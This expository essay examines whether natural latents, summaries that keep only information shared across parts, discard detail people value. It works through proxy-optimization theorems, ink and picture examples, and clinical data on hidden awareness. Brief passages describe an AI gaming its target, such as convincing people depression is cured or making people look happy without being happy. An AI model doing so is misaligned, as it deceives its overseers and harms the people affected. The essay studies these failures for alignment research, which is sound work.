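# Value-relevant information that natural abstractions discard as non-redundant detail

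## How a natural latent separates shared information from detail

A natural latent is a mathematical summary of several parts of the world. It keeps the information that the parts share and drops whatever belongs to one part alone. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) use the idea to work out when two minds that model the same world differently must have a concept in common. This question matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, because someone who gives a machine a goal in terms of "trees" or "health" needs the machine to have the same concept.

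A natural latent drops detail that is found in only one place, and some of what people value is detail of this kind, such as what a particular person feels or whether an irreplaceable object survives. If an optimizer (any process that searches for the actions that score best on a target) is given a natural latent as its target, it might meet the target perfectly while destroying these things. This can happen even when the latent is measured correctly, because a summary can be accurate about everything it covers and still leave out what matters. How serious the problem is depends a good deal on what a natural latent drops and why.

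### Entropy, and why most information stays local

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and the measure goes by the name of entropy. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

One fair coin flip has one bit of entropy. Ten independent fair flips have ten bits, because there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely results. A flip of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the outcome. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X, and it is zero exactly when X determines Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y on average, and it is zero when X and Y are independent.

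*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) describes the natural abstraction hypothesis as the conjecture that complicated low-level systems have small high-level summaries and that many different kinds of mind come to use the same ones. Such a summary is called a natural abstraction. A further conjecture is that these summaries consist of redundant information, meaning information that can be read off from many different places. People sometimes conflate the two conjectures, but the first could be true without the second, since minds might converge on shared concepts for some reason that has little to do with redundancy.

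The usual example is a spinning gear. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022) considers patches of the gear's surface a few nanometres across, each containing about a hundred atoms. Averaging the atoms' motion around the gear's centre in any one patch gives a fair estimate of how fast the whole gear turns. But a patch on the far side of the gear holds no usable trace of a single atom's jitter, and for someone who already knows the rotation speed, the jitter in one patch doesn't help predict the jitter in a distant one.

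Most information behaves like the jitter because of locality, noise and chaos. Physical influences are local, so a fact about one place reaches a distant place only through all the layers in between, and each layer adds noise. If a line of clerks passes along the result of a fair coin flip, and each clerk miscopies the previous note one time in ten, the first note carries 0.53 bits about the flip and the tenth carries only 0.008. Chaos, the tendency of tiny differences to grow quickly, means that information in physical systems can be lost after only a few layers. Information survives over long distances only if each layer copies it almost perfectly, which also makes it readable from every layer. In a box of gas at equilibrium, the temperature survives in this way, but the positions and velocities of the molecules do not.

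Chan, Lang and Jenner list as a separate claim that most information in our universe is not redundant. It matters because if nearly everything were redundant, describing abstractions as redundant information would rule out very little. The claim also implies that a natural abstraction leaves out almost all information, measured in bits. Most of what it leaves out is thermal noise that nobody would miss, which is much of the hypothesis's appeal, but the number of bits doesn't show whether anything else is lost with the noise.

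### Parts, mediation and redundancy

The formal version starts with a set of parts, which are observable variables X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, such as the states of separate regions of a gas or batches of coin flips. Somebody has to choose the parts, and researchers dispute how much the choice matters. An agent's world model, its internal model of its surroundings, typically includes variables that the agent infers but never observes directly. These are called latent variables, or latents, and are usually written Λ (capital lambda). A natural latent is a latent that meets two conditions over the chosen parts.

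The condition called mediation is that the parts are independent of one another once the latent is known:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

Someone who knows the temperature of the gas learns nothing more about the molecules on the right by looking at the molecules on the left. The latent, here the temperature, already contains all the information the two regions share.

Redundancy requires that one can work out the latent, at least approximately, from any single part:

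H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

Here ε (epsilon) is an error in bits, and the condition holds exactly when ε is zero. Any one region of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature.

A natural latent must contain enough information to satisfy mediation, but not so much that it violates redundancy. A latent that lists every fact about every part mediates trivially, since it leaves nothing to correlate, but no single part is enough to reconstruct the list. A constant is trivially redundant because it contains no information, but it mediates only if the parts were already independent. The discarded detail is whatever remains unknown about the parts once the latent is known, and its size is H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ).

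Many sets of parts have no natural latent. In the exact case with two parts, redundancy requires some function of X₁ to always equal some function of X₂, and mediation requires the parts to be independent given that shared value. Three flips of a coin with unknown bias, for example, have no natural latent. The flips are independent given the bias, but one flip is far too little to estimate it. A variable that can be read from a single flip holds at most one bit, so it must be either the flip itself, which the other flips don't determine, or a constant, which leaves the flips correlated. With 1,000 flips in two batches of 500, each batch gives roughly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias (to the precision that 500 flips can support) is an approximate natural latent over the batches.

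A more permissive condition, weak redundancy, requires only that the latent can be worked out from all the parts with any one left out. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times. Any 999 rolls yield almost the same estimate of the bias as the full set, so single rolls can serve as parts. However, the error bound is looser and grows with the number of parts, so they prefer to group the rolls into two large batches and require full redundancy.

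The definition above is the "deterministic" version of a natural latent. Earlier work used a "stochastic" version, in which the latent may contain its own randomness, and redundancy means only that someone who has seen one part learns nothing more about the latent from another. The forum version of *Natural Latents* announced a proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, but later added a correction that the proof had a fatal flaw. In August 2026, a post called *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* supplied a new proof. The stricter deterministic definition therefore loses little generality, though the errors grow somewhat.

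### Why a mediator determines everything redundant

Most of the interesting properties of natural latents follow from one theorem. If a latent M mediates between the parts and a variable R is redundant over them, then M determines R.

In the exact case with two parts, mediation means that X₁ and X₂ vary independently once M is fixed. R is a function of either part alone, so changing one part while the other stays the same cannot change R. R must therefore be constant once M is fixed. Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a flow in which all information shared between the parts has to go through the mediator, including R, which both parts contain in full.

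The approximate case is nearly as short. *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms*, a post that restates the theorem without the diagrams of the original, arrives at a bound of this form:

H(R | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂).

The left side is the uncertainty about R for someone who knows M. The right side contains the mediation error, which is the information the parts still share given M, and one redundancy error for each part. If all three errors are small, M very nearly determines R.

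A natural latent Λ is both a mediator and redundant. Because Λ is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so Λ is the smallest mediator. Any latent that accounts for all the connections between the parts contains at least the information in Λ. Because Λ is a mediator, it determines every other redundant variable, so it is also the largest redundant variable and contains any information that can be read from every part. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. They are the same summary under different labels, like a temperature given in Celsius and in Fahrenheit.

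No redundant summary of the same parts keeps more information than a natural latent does, so choosing a different one cannot recover the discarded detail. That would require changing the parts or giving up one of the conditions.

Real cases are approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely initially. She flips it 1,000 times and computes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's median is almost redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same median. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, compared with about one bit for someone who has seen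 neither. Their general bound counts this error twice, so it guarantees that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The inequality above keeps the two redundancy errors separate, and since one of them is zero, it gives a bound of 0.058 bits.

(The median is not itself a natural latent. A coin with a bias of 0.6 and a coin with a bias of 0.9 both come out "heads", so for someone who knows only the median, the two batches still have plenty in common.)

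The 0.058 bits is an average over all possible coins, and nearly all of it comes from the 6% or so that are within about 0.03 of fair. For those coins, there is close to a full bit of uncertainty about the median. For a coin that clearly favours one side, the two medians agree almost every time, so there is almost no uncertainty. A variable can therefore count as approximately redundant while being hardly redundant at all in a small fraction of cases, and one cannot tell from ε alone whether the error is concentrated like this or spread evenly.

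### Two pictures with the same green lines

Suppose an artist covers a sheet of paper with random green and purple lines. She copies only the green lines onto a second sheet and gives it to a friend, who adds random purple lines of his own. The two finished pictures are the parts. If the green lines contain 10 bits and the purple lines in each picture contain 20, with every arrangement equally likely, then each picture contains 30 bits. Together the pictures contain 50 bits, because the green lines are the same in both and count only once.

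The natural latent is the green lines. Given the green lines, the purple lines on one sheet are no guide to those on the other, so mediation holds exactly. Both sheets show all the green lines, so redundancy holds exactly too. Other summaries fail in one direction or the other:

| Candidate summary | Bits it holds | Shared bits it misses | Bits still unknown to someone who sees the less helpful picture |
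|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Half of the green lines | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| All of the green lines | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The whole first picture | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Both pictures | 50 | 0 | 20 |

Only the green lines have a zero in both of the last two columns. The latent holds 10 bits and discards the other 40. Each set of green lines fits 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions of each picture and about 1.1 trillion versions of the pair. Any function of the latent has the same value for all of these versions.

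### What the discarding pays for

Wentworth and Lorell require redundancy because of what they want to guarantee, even though the whole first picture would work as a mediator and keeps 20 bits that the green lines lose.

In their set-up, Alice and Bob have world models that make the same predictions about two parts, X₁ and X₂. They agree on what the parts are but may explain their predictions with quite different latents. Alice may assume only that Bob's latent mediates between the parts, as any latent that fully explains their connection must. She wants to be sure that her own latent is a function of his, so that he could, in principle, compute anything she means by it from concepts he already has. She can be sure of this if and only if her latent is a natural latent.

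One direction follows from the theorem that any mediator determines a natural latent. The other direction explains why a natural latent discards non-redundant detail. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Once X₁ is fixed, it has no variation left to share with X₂. So if Bob's latent is to determine Alice's whichever one he chooses, hers must be a function of X₁. Bob could also choose X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well, and these two requirements together make up the redundancy condition.

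In the pictures, if Alice has a concept that involves a purple line from the first sheet, and Bob thinks entirely in terms of the second sheet, he can't work out what her concept refers to. The same problem arises if her concept involves a purple line from the second sheet and Bob thinks in terms of the first. Alice can therefore rely only on the green lines. If all she knows about Bob is that he predicts the same things and that his latent mediates, no construction can keep the purple lines and still guarantee that he can work out what her concepts refer to.

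The theorem does not guarantee that Bob shares detail such as the purple lines, but he may know all about them or be able to look at them, and then he and Alice can discuss them as easily as anything else. It also does not establish how often minds share such detail. Wentworth and Lorell do expect natural latents to be widely shared in practice. Their intuition, which the theorems do not cover, is that a system that must predict some observations from others through a narrow channel has reason to keep the smallest mediator, and one that must not depend too heavily on any single input has reason to track the largest redundant variable.

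### Information that no single part contains

The purple lines are private: each belongs to one picture. A natural latent also leaves out information of another sort, which belongs to no part in particular. Chan, Lang and Jenner borrow the vocabulary for it from partial information decomposition, a technique that splits up what two variables reveal about a third. Redundant information is available from either variable, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from both together. (Exact measures of the three are contentious. The properties that researchers wanted in a measure of redundancy turned out to be jointly impossible, and several rival definitions now compete.)

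Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the results of two independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1. Their exclusive or (XOR) is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Someone who knows only X₁ can't tell whether the bits match, because X₂ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the same is true for someone who knows only X₂. Someone who knows both can compute the XOR with certainty, so the XOR is a full bit of information about the pair that neither X₁ nor X₂ provides any of alone.

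The natural latent over these two bits is empty. The bits are independent, so a constant mediates between them, and by the theorem that constant determines every redundant variable, so every redundant variable is constant too. Both bits of the pair's entropy are discarded as detail, including whether the bits match. The art project has similar facts. When one sheet lies over the other, the purple lines on the two sheets may or may not cross. The green lines don't show whether they do, and finding out generally requires both pictures.

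The outcome changes if we add a third part, a note that records the XOR of the two bits. Any two of the three parts then determine the third. Under full redundancy no natural latent exists, because the parts are linked but only a constant can be read from every part individually. Under weak redundancy a natural latent does exist, and it contains both bits, because any two parts are enough to recover them. The same information about the original pair was wholly discarded before the note was added.

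A natural latent can leave out even an ordinary concept, depending on how the system is divided into parts. A single atom can rarely be used to tell whether an animal is a dog or a cat, so if the parts are atoms, the latent omits "dog" along with the thermal jitter. Dividing the animal into large chunks instead brings "dog" back. For cases where a better choice of parts does not help, researchers have proposed changes to the definition of a natural latent.

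## The case that an optimizer can meet the target and destroy the value

A target built from the green lines alone gives the same score to about 1.1 trillion versions of the two pictures. The objection to using natural latents as targets is that people may care a great deal which version they get. It has four premises:

1. The target is a function of the natural latent.
2. What people value depends partly on discarded detail.
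3. The optimizer can change that detail.
4. Nothing in the target rewards preserving it.

If all four are true, the optimizer can get the best possible score in a world that has lost much of what people valued.

Researchers have proposed targets much like the one in premise 1. *Convergence of abstractions*, a research group's outline of its work on abstraction, describes building a machine-learning system whose world model represents human values accurately enough, then wrapping it in a simpler optimizer that targets this representation. The group adds that this is far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence. *The Pointers Problem* gives a reason to look for values inside a world model, which is that people care about things like "people" and "trees", and these are latent variables in their own models of the world. But such latents need not be natural latents. For example, a person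 can have a latent for one particular house, and most of what it tracks may exist nowhere else.

Premise 4 doesn't quite follow from premise 1. A function of the latent can't directly reward anything the latent leaves out, but preserving the detail might be a means to the target. A restorer whose pay depends only on the green lines will still be careful with the purple ones if scraping them off would damage the green.

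The main replies each challenge a particular premise. Some people deny premise 2, holding that what people care about is itself redundant. *Natural Abstractions* similarly remarks that people usually care more about high-level structures, such as their families or status, than about exact physical configurations. Others deny premise 1. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation assigns a latent to every subset of the parts, including single parts, so a target could draw on those latents as well. Another view is that values should decide which details a summary keeps, in which case the target is not a function of the natural latent at all. Attempts to make optimizers leave unmeasured things alone challenge premise 3, by limiting what the optimizer can change, or premise 4, by penalizing it for changes.

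### Loss through indifference

The premises show only that the optimizer can destroy value without lowering its score. This can happen, for example, if its objective neither rewards nor penalizes preserving the detail.

Suppose the easiest way to get the right green lines onto the first sheet is to repaint the whole sheet, and the optimizer paints new purple lines at random. Its score is perfect. If the owner valued the exact original purple pattern, the chance that the new lines match it is 1 in 1,048,576.

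These odds depend on how particular the owner is about the pattern. If a thousand purple patterns would do equally well, one of them turns up about once in a thousand repaintings. If half of all patterns would do, the odds are even, and if the owner only wants some purple lines, repainting does no harm. Indifference is therefore most dangerous when value depends on one specific arrangement, as with an irreplaceable object, and harmless when any arrangement is as good as another, as with the thermal jitter of a gas.

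The optimizer need not repaint the sheet, since leaving it alone would score just as well. Whether it disturbs the detail depends on what else it is doing and how much of the world it can rearrange. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings or its designer's wishes with one that understands its surroundings thoroughly but maximizes an arbitrary reward function. The first achieves very little, good or bad. An untrained humanoid robot, for example, falls over and lies there. The second may turn its surroundings into something that looks nothing like the present world.

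So random actions mostly leave the purple lines where they are, but if an agent able to bring about any outcome chose one at random, the lines would almost certainly move. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent whose fixed objective scores outcomes produces catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. They measure that information as the mutual information between the designer's true reward function and the objective, which can't exceed the number of bits in the designer's message to the agent. The result covers misspecified objectives in general, not omissions in particular. It makes premise 3 more plausible for more capable optimizers but doesn't affect the plausibility of premise 2.

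### Loss through competition for resources

The optimizer may also have a reason to remove the detail. Suppose an artist divides 10 units of ink between green (g) and purple (p). The value of the result is √(gp), but the target is only g.

| Green ink (the target) | Purple ink | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An even split gives the highest value, 5. An optimizer that maximizes only green ink uses all 10 units on it, and the value is 0. The target and the value rise together up to the even split, so anyone who checked the target only over that range would have found it a good guide. After that, the value falls fastest at the end, where losing the last unit of purple lowers it by 3.

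Any reward for keeping the old purple lines, however small, is enough to save them if repainting gains the optimizer nothing, but a small reward for purple changes nothing when ink is limited. If the target is g + 0.1p, moving a unit of ink from purple to green gains 0.9 points, so the artist still ends up with 10 units of green and none of purple.

The example also depends on the formula for value. If the value were g + 0.1p, the even split would be worth 5.5 and the all-green picture 10. The optimizer would remove all the purple ink even though it would matter, and the result would still be better than before. Premise 2 is therefore too weak to show that optimization would end in disaster. The objection works only if no amount of the target can make up for the lost detail.

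### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study competition of this kind in a general model. A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute a human cares about. The human's utility U(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so raising any attribute uses up resources. Each attribute i has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

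The human can't list everything they care about, so they give a robot a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in those J attributes. The robot then moves the world gradually through feasible states, and its proxy score approaches the highest attainable value, or grows without limit if there is none.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value there. To prove this, suppose the world has settled with some unmentioned attribute above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly leaves the proxy score unchanged and frees some resources. Spending those resources on a mentioned attribute raises the proxy score, so the robot had not finished optimizing, which contradicts the assumption that the world had settled. In the ink example, L is 2,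 J is 1 and the purple ink goes to zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal", because the unmentioned attributes might matter little. Their second theorem gives a condition for serious harm: for every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either breaks the constraint or takes utility below u. The condition holds if and only if optimizing any incomplete proxy drives utility down to any given level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. It typically holds because of diminishing returns. For instance, it holds if U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, the resources needed for another unit never drop below some fixed amount, and the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks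 towards zero, without ever rising, as an attribute grows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feasible state has each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy is the sum of any two attributes, the optimum puts those two at about 7.1 and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their runs, which started from a state with high diversity and well-being, optimizing any pair of attributes eventually left utility lower than at the start.

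### What it takes for the omission to do harm

As Neth explains in *Against Proxy Optimization*, the second theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Under the theorem, optimization would reduce utility by an arbitrarily large amount if some attribute left out of the proxy could fall low enough, but perhaps none can. In Neth's example, the attributes are happiness x and beauty y, neither can go below zero, utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing a proxy that includes only happiness brings happiness to about 4.25 and beauty to zero, so utility is about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a slight improvement if it started at (2, 2), where utility is 4.

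The compactness condition also rules out any utility function with a floor. If utility can never go below zero, every state is worth at least −1, and the states that satisfy the resource constraint extend without limit because the constraint allows attributes to fall indefinitely. Neth finds this implausible, since proxies can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the ink example, the artist loses everything, but the second theorem doesn't apply because value never falls below zero.

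Neth keeps the first theorem and replaces compactness with one of two conditions. One of these, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. The optimizer's final state is therefore not the best one available. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) has a result of about this strength for language models trained by reinforcement learning. If the true reward is the training reward plus a missing component, and that component favours a different policy, then the best policy for the training reward is strictly worse than the best policy for the true reward. Under either result, the loss could be very small, and the outcome could still be a large improvement on the present.

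Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It requires that some attribute the proxy omits is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Together with the first theorem, it implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The ink example meets the condition from any starting point with some ink of each colour, because every picture without purple has zero value.

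Actual Balance is, in effect, the stronger version of premise 2 that the objection needs. Neth supports it by suggesting that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so reducing something important to its minimum would lose more value than any gain elsewhere could make up for. That is easy to believe of some attributes but hard to believe of most discarded details, so anyone making the objection has to identify particular details that qualify. The result also concerns only where optimization ends up, not how soon things start to get worse, and it allows for a long period of real improvement first.

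### The remedies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine three remedies, all by proof and not by experiment.

The simplest remedy requires the robot to keep every unmentioned attribute at its current value. The human gives it their own utility function with those attributes fixed, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Suppose the artist has used 2 units of green ink and 5 of purple, with 3 left over. An optimizer that must leave the purple unchanged can still raise the green to 5, which increases the value from about 3.2 to 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to get a robot to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed.

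Another remedy is to let the human replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one before the human can react. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. A better result requires assuming that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never changes an attribute more than it needs to for the proxy score it achieves. The human then chooses as proxy attributes the ones where an extra unit of resources currently adds most to utility. Close enough to the current state, any gain in this proxy is a gain in utility. The human updates the choice as the world changes, and utility keeps rising as long as the robot is slow relative to the updates and the most valuable attributes are not all tied. With 2 units of green ink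 and 8 of purple, extra green is worth more, so the human sets green as the target and stops the robot at the even split.

The guarantee assumes that the robot is efficient, meaning that it takes from unmentioned attributes only when doing so raises its score. It therefore doesn't cover losses through indifference, such as when a robot replaces the purple lines for no gain.

Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. If the proxy always consists of the attributes with the highest and the lowest return on resources, and everything else stays fixed, the world converges on the best feasible state. Neth objects that the human would need to measure every attribute and how much each contributes to utility, and people usually use a proxy because they can't do that. In the case of discarded detail, somebody would have to look at the purple lines directly, which is easy with a picture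 but may not be with another person's feelings.

### Is discarded detail an unmentioned attribute?

Changing either of the two leaves the target's score the same, which is the property that matters most for the objection. In other respects, the match is partial.

An attribute in the model is a quantity that is better when there is more of it, whereas discarded detail is often a matter of which pattern is present. Defining an attribute such as "similarity to the original purple lines" turns a pattern into a quantity. But the first theorem still doesn't apply, because it requires that lowering an attribute frees resources, and one arrangement of purple lines takes as much ink as another. The optimizer therefore has no reason to destroy the original pattern or to preserve it. The theorem does apply to detail that takes material, energy, space or somebody's time to maintain. Much of what people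 value needs these resources, though keeping a particular arrangement of it may not.

In another respect, the model is broader than the objection, because it also covers omitted attributes that the latent contains. If a designer forgets to mention one of the green lines, the theorem applies, but the designer can add that line to the target because it is in the latent. Discarded detail is harder to restore because no function of the latent contains it.

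The ink example is on the easy side of this distinction as long as the artist must use all 10 units, because the amount of green ink then determines the amount of purple (p = 10 − g). A target that peaks at 5 units of green would secure the full value without including purple. This fails if the artist can leave ink in the bottle or use some of the 10 units for a third colour. Then 5 units of green are compatible with anything from 0 to 5 units of purple, and no function of g alone can distinguish a picture worth 5 from a worthless one.

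### Omission, bad measurement and wrong weights

A target can fail because somebody measures it wrongly or because it leaves something out. *The Pointers Problem* has an example of each. An AI system that sets out to eliminate depression might adopt the goal to "convince humans depression has been cured", and then the measurement no longer tracks depression. The post separately warns against optimizing only the parts of the universe that people can look at or summarize, at the expense of everything else.

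Perfect measurement would prevent one of these failures but not the other. If people could read off exactly how depressed everyone was, an AI system would gain nothing by fooling them. But even if the artist's assistant weighed the green ink to the last milligram, the purple ink would still go to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention a similar distinction from earlier work in AI safety between "negative side effects", where designers leave out features that seem irrelevant but turn out to matter, and "reward hacking", where optimization exploits loopholes in the reward they specified.

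A target can also include everything that matters and still weight it wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) change Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model so that the target strictly increases in every attribute people care about, but may trade those attributes off at different rates than they would. Their companion post, *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, contrasts this with the examples in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, in which somebody forgets to specify a dimension of value such as consciousness or boredom.

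When the feasible states are bounded, the outcome depends on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that if some point on the frontier is worth η or less to humans, there is a target that rewards every attribute and still brings human value down to η or less under unlimited optimization. One of their examples is a restaurant agent whose target rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such targets are highest where the agent has sacrificed satisfaction completely. The theorem shows only that these targets exist, and Cross and colleagues don't estimate how likely training is to produce one.

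The target g + 0.1p belongs to this class. It rewards purple ink, but optimizing it still leaves none. Adding the missing detail to the target therefore only partly answers the objection, because the detail also needs enough weight for the optimizer to spend resources on it.

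## Counterexamples from what a person feels

If a world where nobody feels joy would be worse than the present one, however well it did in other ways, then the target can't make up for the loss of joy, so feelings are a natural place to look for a counterexample. A counterexample must also show that a natural latent leaves feelings out, which depends on whether someone could work out the feeling from any single part.

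A feeling may be redundant over one choice of parts and not over another. The parts could be a person's face, voice and pulse, the regions of their brain, or their whole brain at successive moments.

### Feelings with many outward signs

In their 2024 post *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, Wentworth and Lorell observe that people can recognize a dog from its face, fur, bark or genome, and that many of these features should be independent once we know the animal is a dog. So "is a dog" is roughly a natural latent over the features of one animal. Happiness looks similar, since it shows in a person's face, what they say and how they say it.

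Suppose a person is equally likely to be happy or unhappy, and each sign of the feeling is right nine times in ten. A single sign leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the feeling, which is too much to meet the redundancy condition. But signs can be grouped into batches. If the signs are independent given the feeling, the majority of a batch of eleven is wrong only about three times in 10,000, which leaves less than 0.004 bits. Happiness is therefore very nearly a natural latent over two such batches.

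The assumption of independence is weak. Someone who is putting on a brave face will usually control their voice as well, so the signs match each other even when they don't match the feeling. Suppose the signs follow the appearance a person presents, and this appearance matches the feeling 99 times in 100. Then "appears happy" is the variable that mediates between the batches and can be recovered from either one. The feeling itself nearly meets both conditions, because knowing the appearance leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the feeling. In ordinary life, either variable could therefore serve as the latent if an error of 0.1 bits is acceptable.

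An optimizer can make people look happy without making them happy. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 people look happy and 495 of those are, while 5 of the 500 who look unhappy are happy too. If the target is "appears happy", and it is easier to train people's faces and voices than to improve their lives, the optimizer may end up with 1,000 people who look happy and the same 500 who are. Appearance then matches feeling for 50% of people, down from 99%. The measurements are still accurate, since all 1,000 people do look happy. The figure of 0.08 bits was also correct, but it applied to a world in which few people had the means or the motive to show all the signs of happiness without feeling it.

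A commenter on the same post raises a closely related problem. They argue that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, so is "seems superficially good but is actually bad". Someone who searches a trained model for its concept of "good" therefore has to distinguish it from every possible combination of the two, and knowing that the concept is natural doesn't help. The commenter suspects that this will be easy for a concept like "diamond" and much harder for "human values". They guess that training can pick out the intended concept when the model represents it on a larger scale than the deceptive one, but they offer no experiment, and it isn't obvious why happiness should have the larger scale.

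The comment is somewhat reassuring, though, because "seems happy but isn't" can only be a natural abstraction if the pretence leaves traces in several places, such as a diary, a confession to a friend or a run of sleepless nights. If the parts include enough of these traces, the latent contains both the feeling and the appearance, and a target can be a function of the feeling. The designer still has to pick the right variable. The reply that what people care about is itself redundant relies on such traces.

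### Awareness without outward signs

Some inner states leave no trace in behaviour. Hawkins (2026), in *Can she hear me?*, describes a woman diagnosed as being in a vegetative state, in which patients are awake but show no awareness of their surroundings. In 2006, researchers reported that when they asked her to imagine playing tennis or moving through the rooms of her house, the areas of her brain that became active were indistinguishable from those in healthy volunteers.

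Clinicians call this cognitive motor dissociation, and it isn't especially rare. *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) pooled data from six centres on 353 adults with brain injuries. Trained staff examined each patient at the bedside using a standard scale that includes whether the patient follows spoken commands. Within seven days of this examination, researchers gave the patient commands such as "imagine playing tennis" or "open and close your hand" and looked for a brain response. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, or electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp, or both. The bedside examiners did not know the brain results.

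Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to commands, 60 responded on at least one of the brain measures. That is 25%, so for someone who knows only that a patient doesn't visibly respond, the uncertainty about the brain result is

−0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Complete ignorance would be one bit, and redundancy needs a figure close to zero.

The 241 patients include 101 who showed some behavioural sign of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. The other 140 were in a coma or a vegetative state, and 28 of them (20%) responded on a brain measure. The uncertainty for this group is 0.72 bits, so redundancy still clearly fails.

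Awareness may be more common than these test results suggest. Among the 112 patients who did follow commands at the bedside, 43 (38%) responded on the brain measures. Bodien and colleagues note that the tasks probably demand more memory and sustained attention than a bedside command does, and that the analysis deliberately guards against false positives, which makes it miss some real responses. Hawkins mentions a patient who failed a similar test and later recovered enough to report that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Nobody knows whether the test missed the same share of patients in both groups, but if it did, about 65% of the visibly unresponsive patients could follow commands, and the uncertainty would be 0.94 bits.

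The 25% isn't a reliable estimate for unresponsive patients in general either. The patients were a convenience sample, and those with long-standing injuries had all survived and reached a specialized centre. The proportion also ranged from 2% to 45% across the six sites, so the uncertainty left by behaviour would range from 0.14 to 0.99 bits.

Adding the brain measures to the list of parts does not make awareness redundant, because the two measures, fMRI and EEG, hardly agree. Their agreement had a kappa between 0.02 and 0.04, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Weak redundancy fails as well, because when a patient responds on only one measure, leaving that measure out loses the information. Some of the disagreement is surely noise, which better instruments could reduce. Bodien and colleagues also suggest that awareness may fluctuate between tests, or that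 the two techniques may not measure quite the same thing.

### Why a small average error is not enough

The 0.81 bits of uncertainty applies to patients who don't visibly respond, but redundancy is averaged over everyone the model covers. Suppose one person in 10,000 is in this condition, and behaviour shows whether everyone else can follow commands. The average uncertainty is then about 0.00008 bits. By this measure, "can follow commands" is an excellent approximate natural latent over behaviour, much better than the median of Carol's coin flips, which had an error of 0.058 bits.

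So the study provides a counterexample among patients on a neurological ward, but hardly one across the whole population. A defender of natural latents can fairly say that the concept of awareness survives, but it's less clear that this helps the patients. If an optimizer runs the ward and its target depends only on visible behaviour, it gets the same score whether the woman imagining tennis is comfortable or in pain. Rare cases add little to ε, but people don't usually think a patient's pain matters less because her condition is rare.

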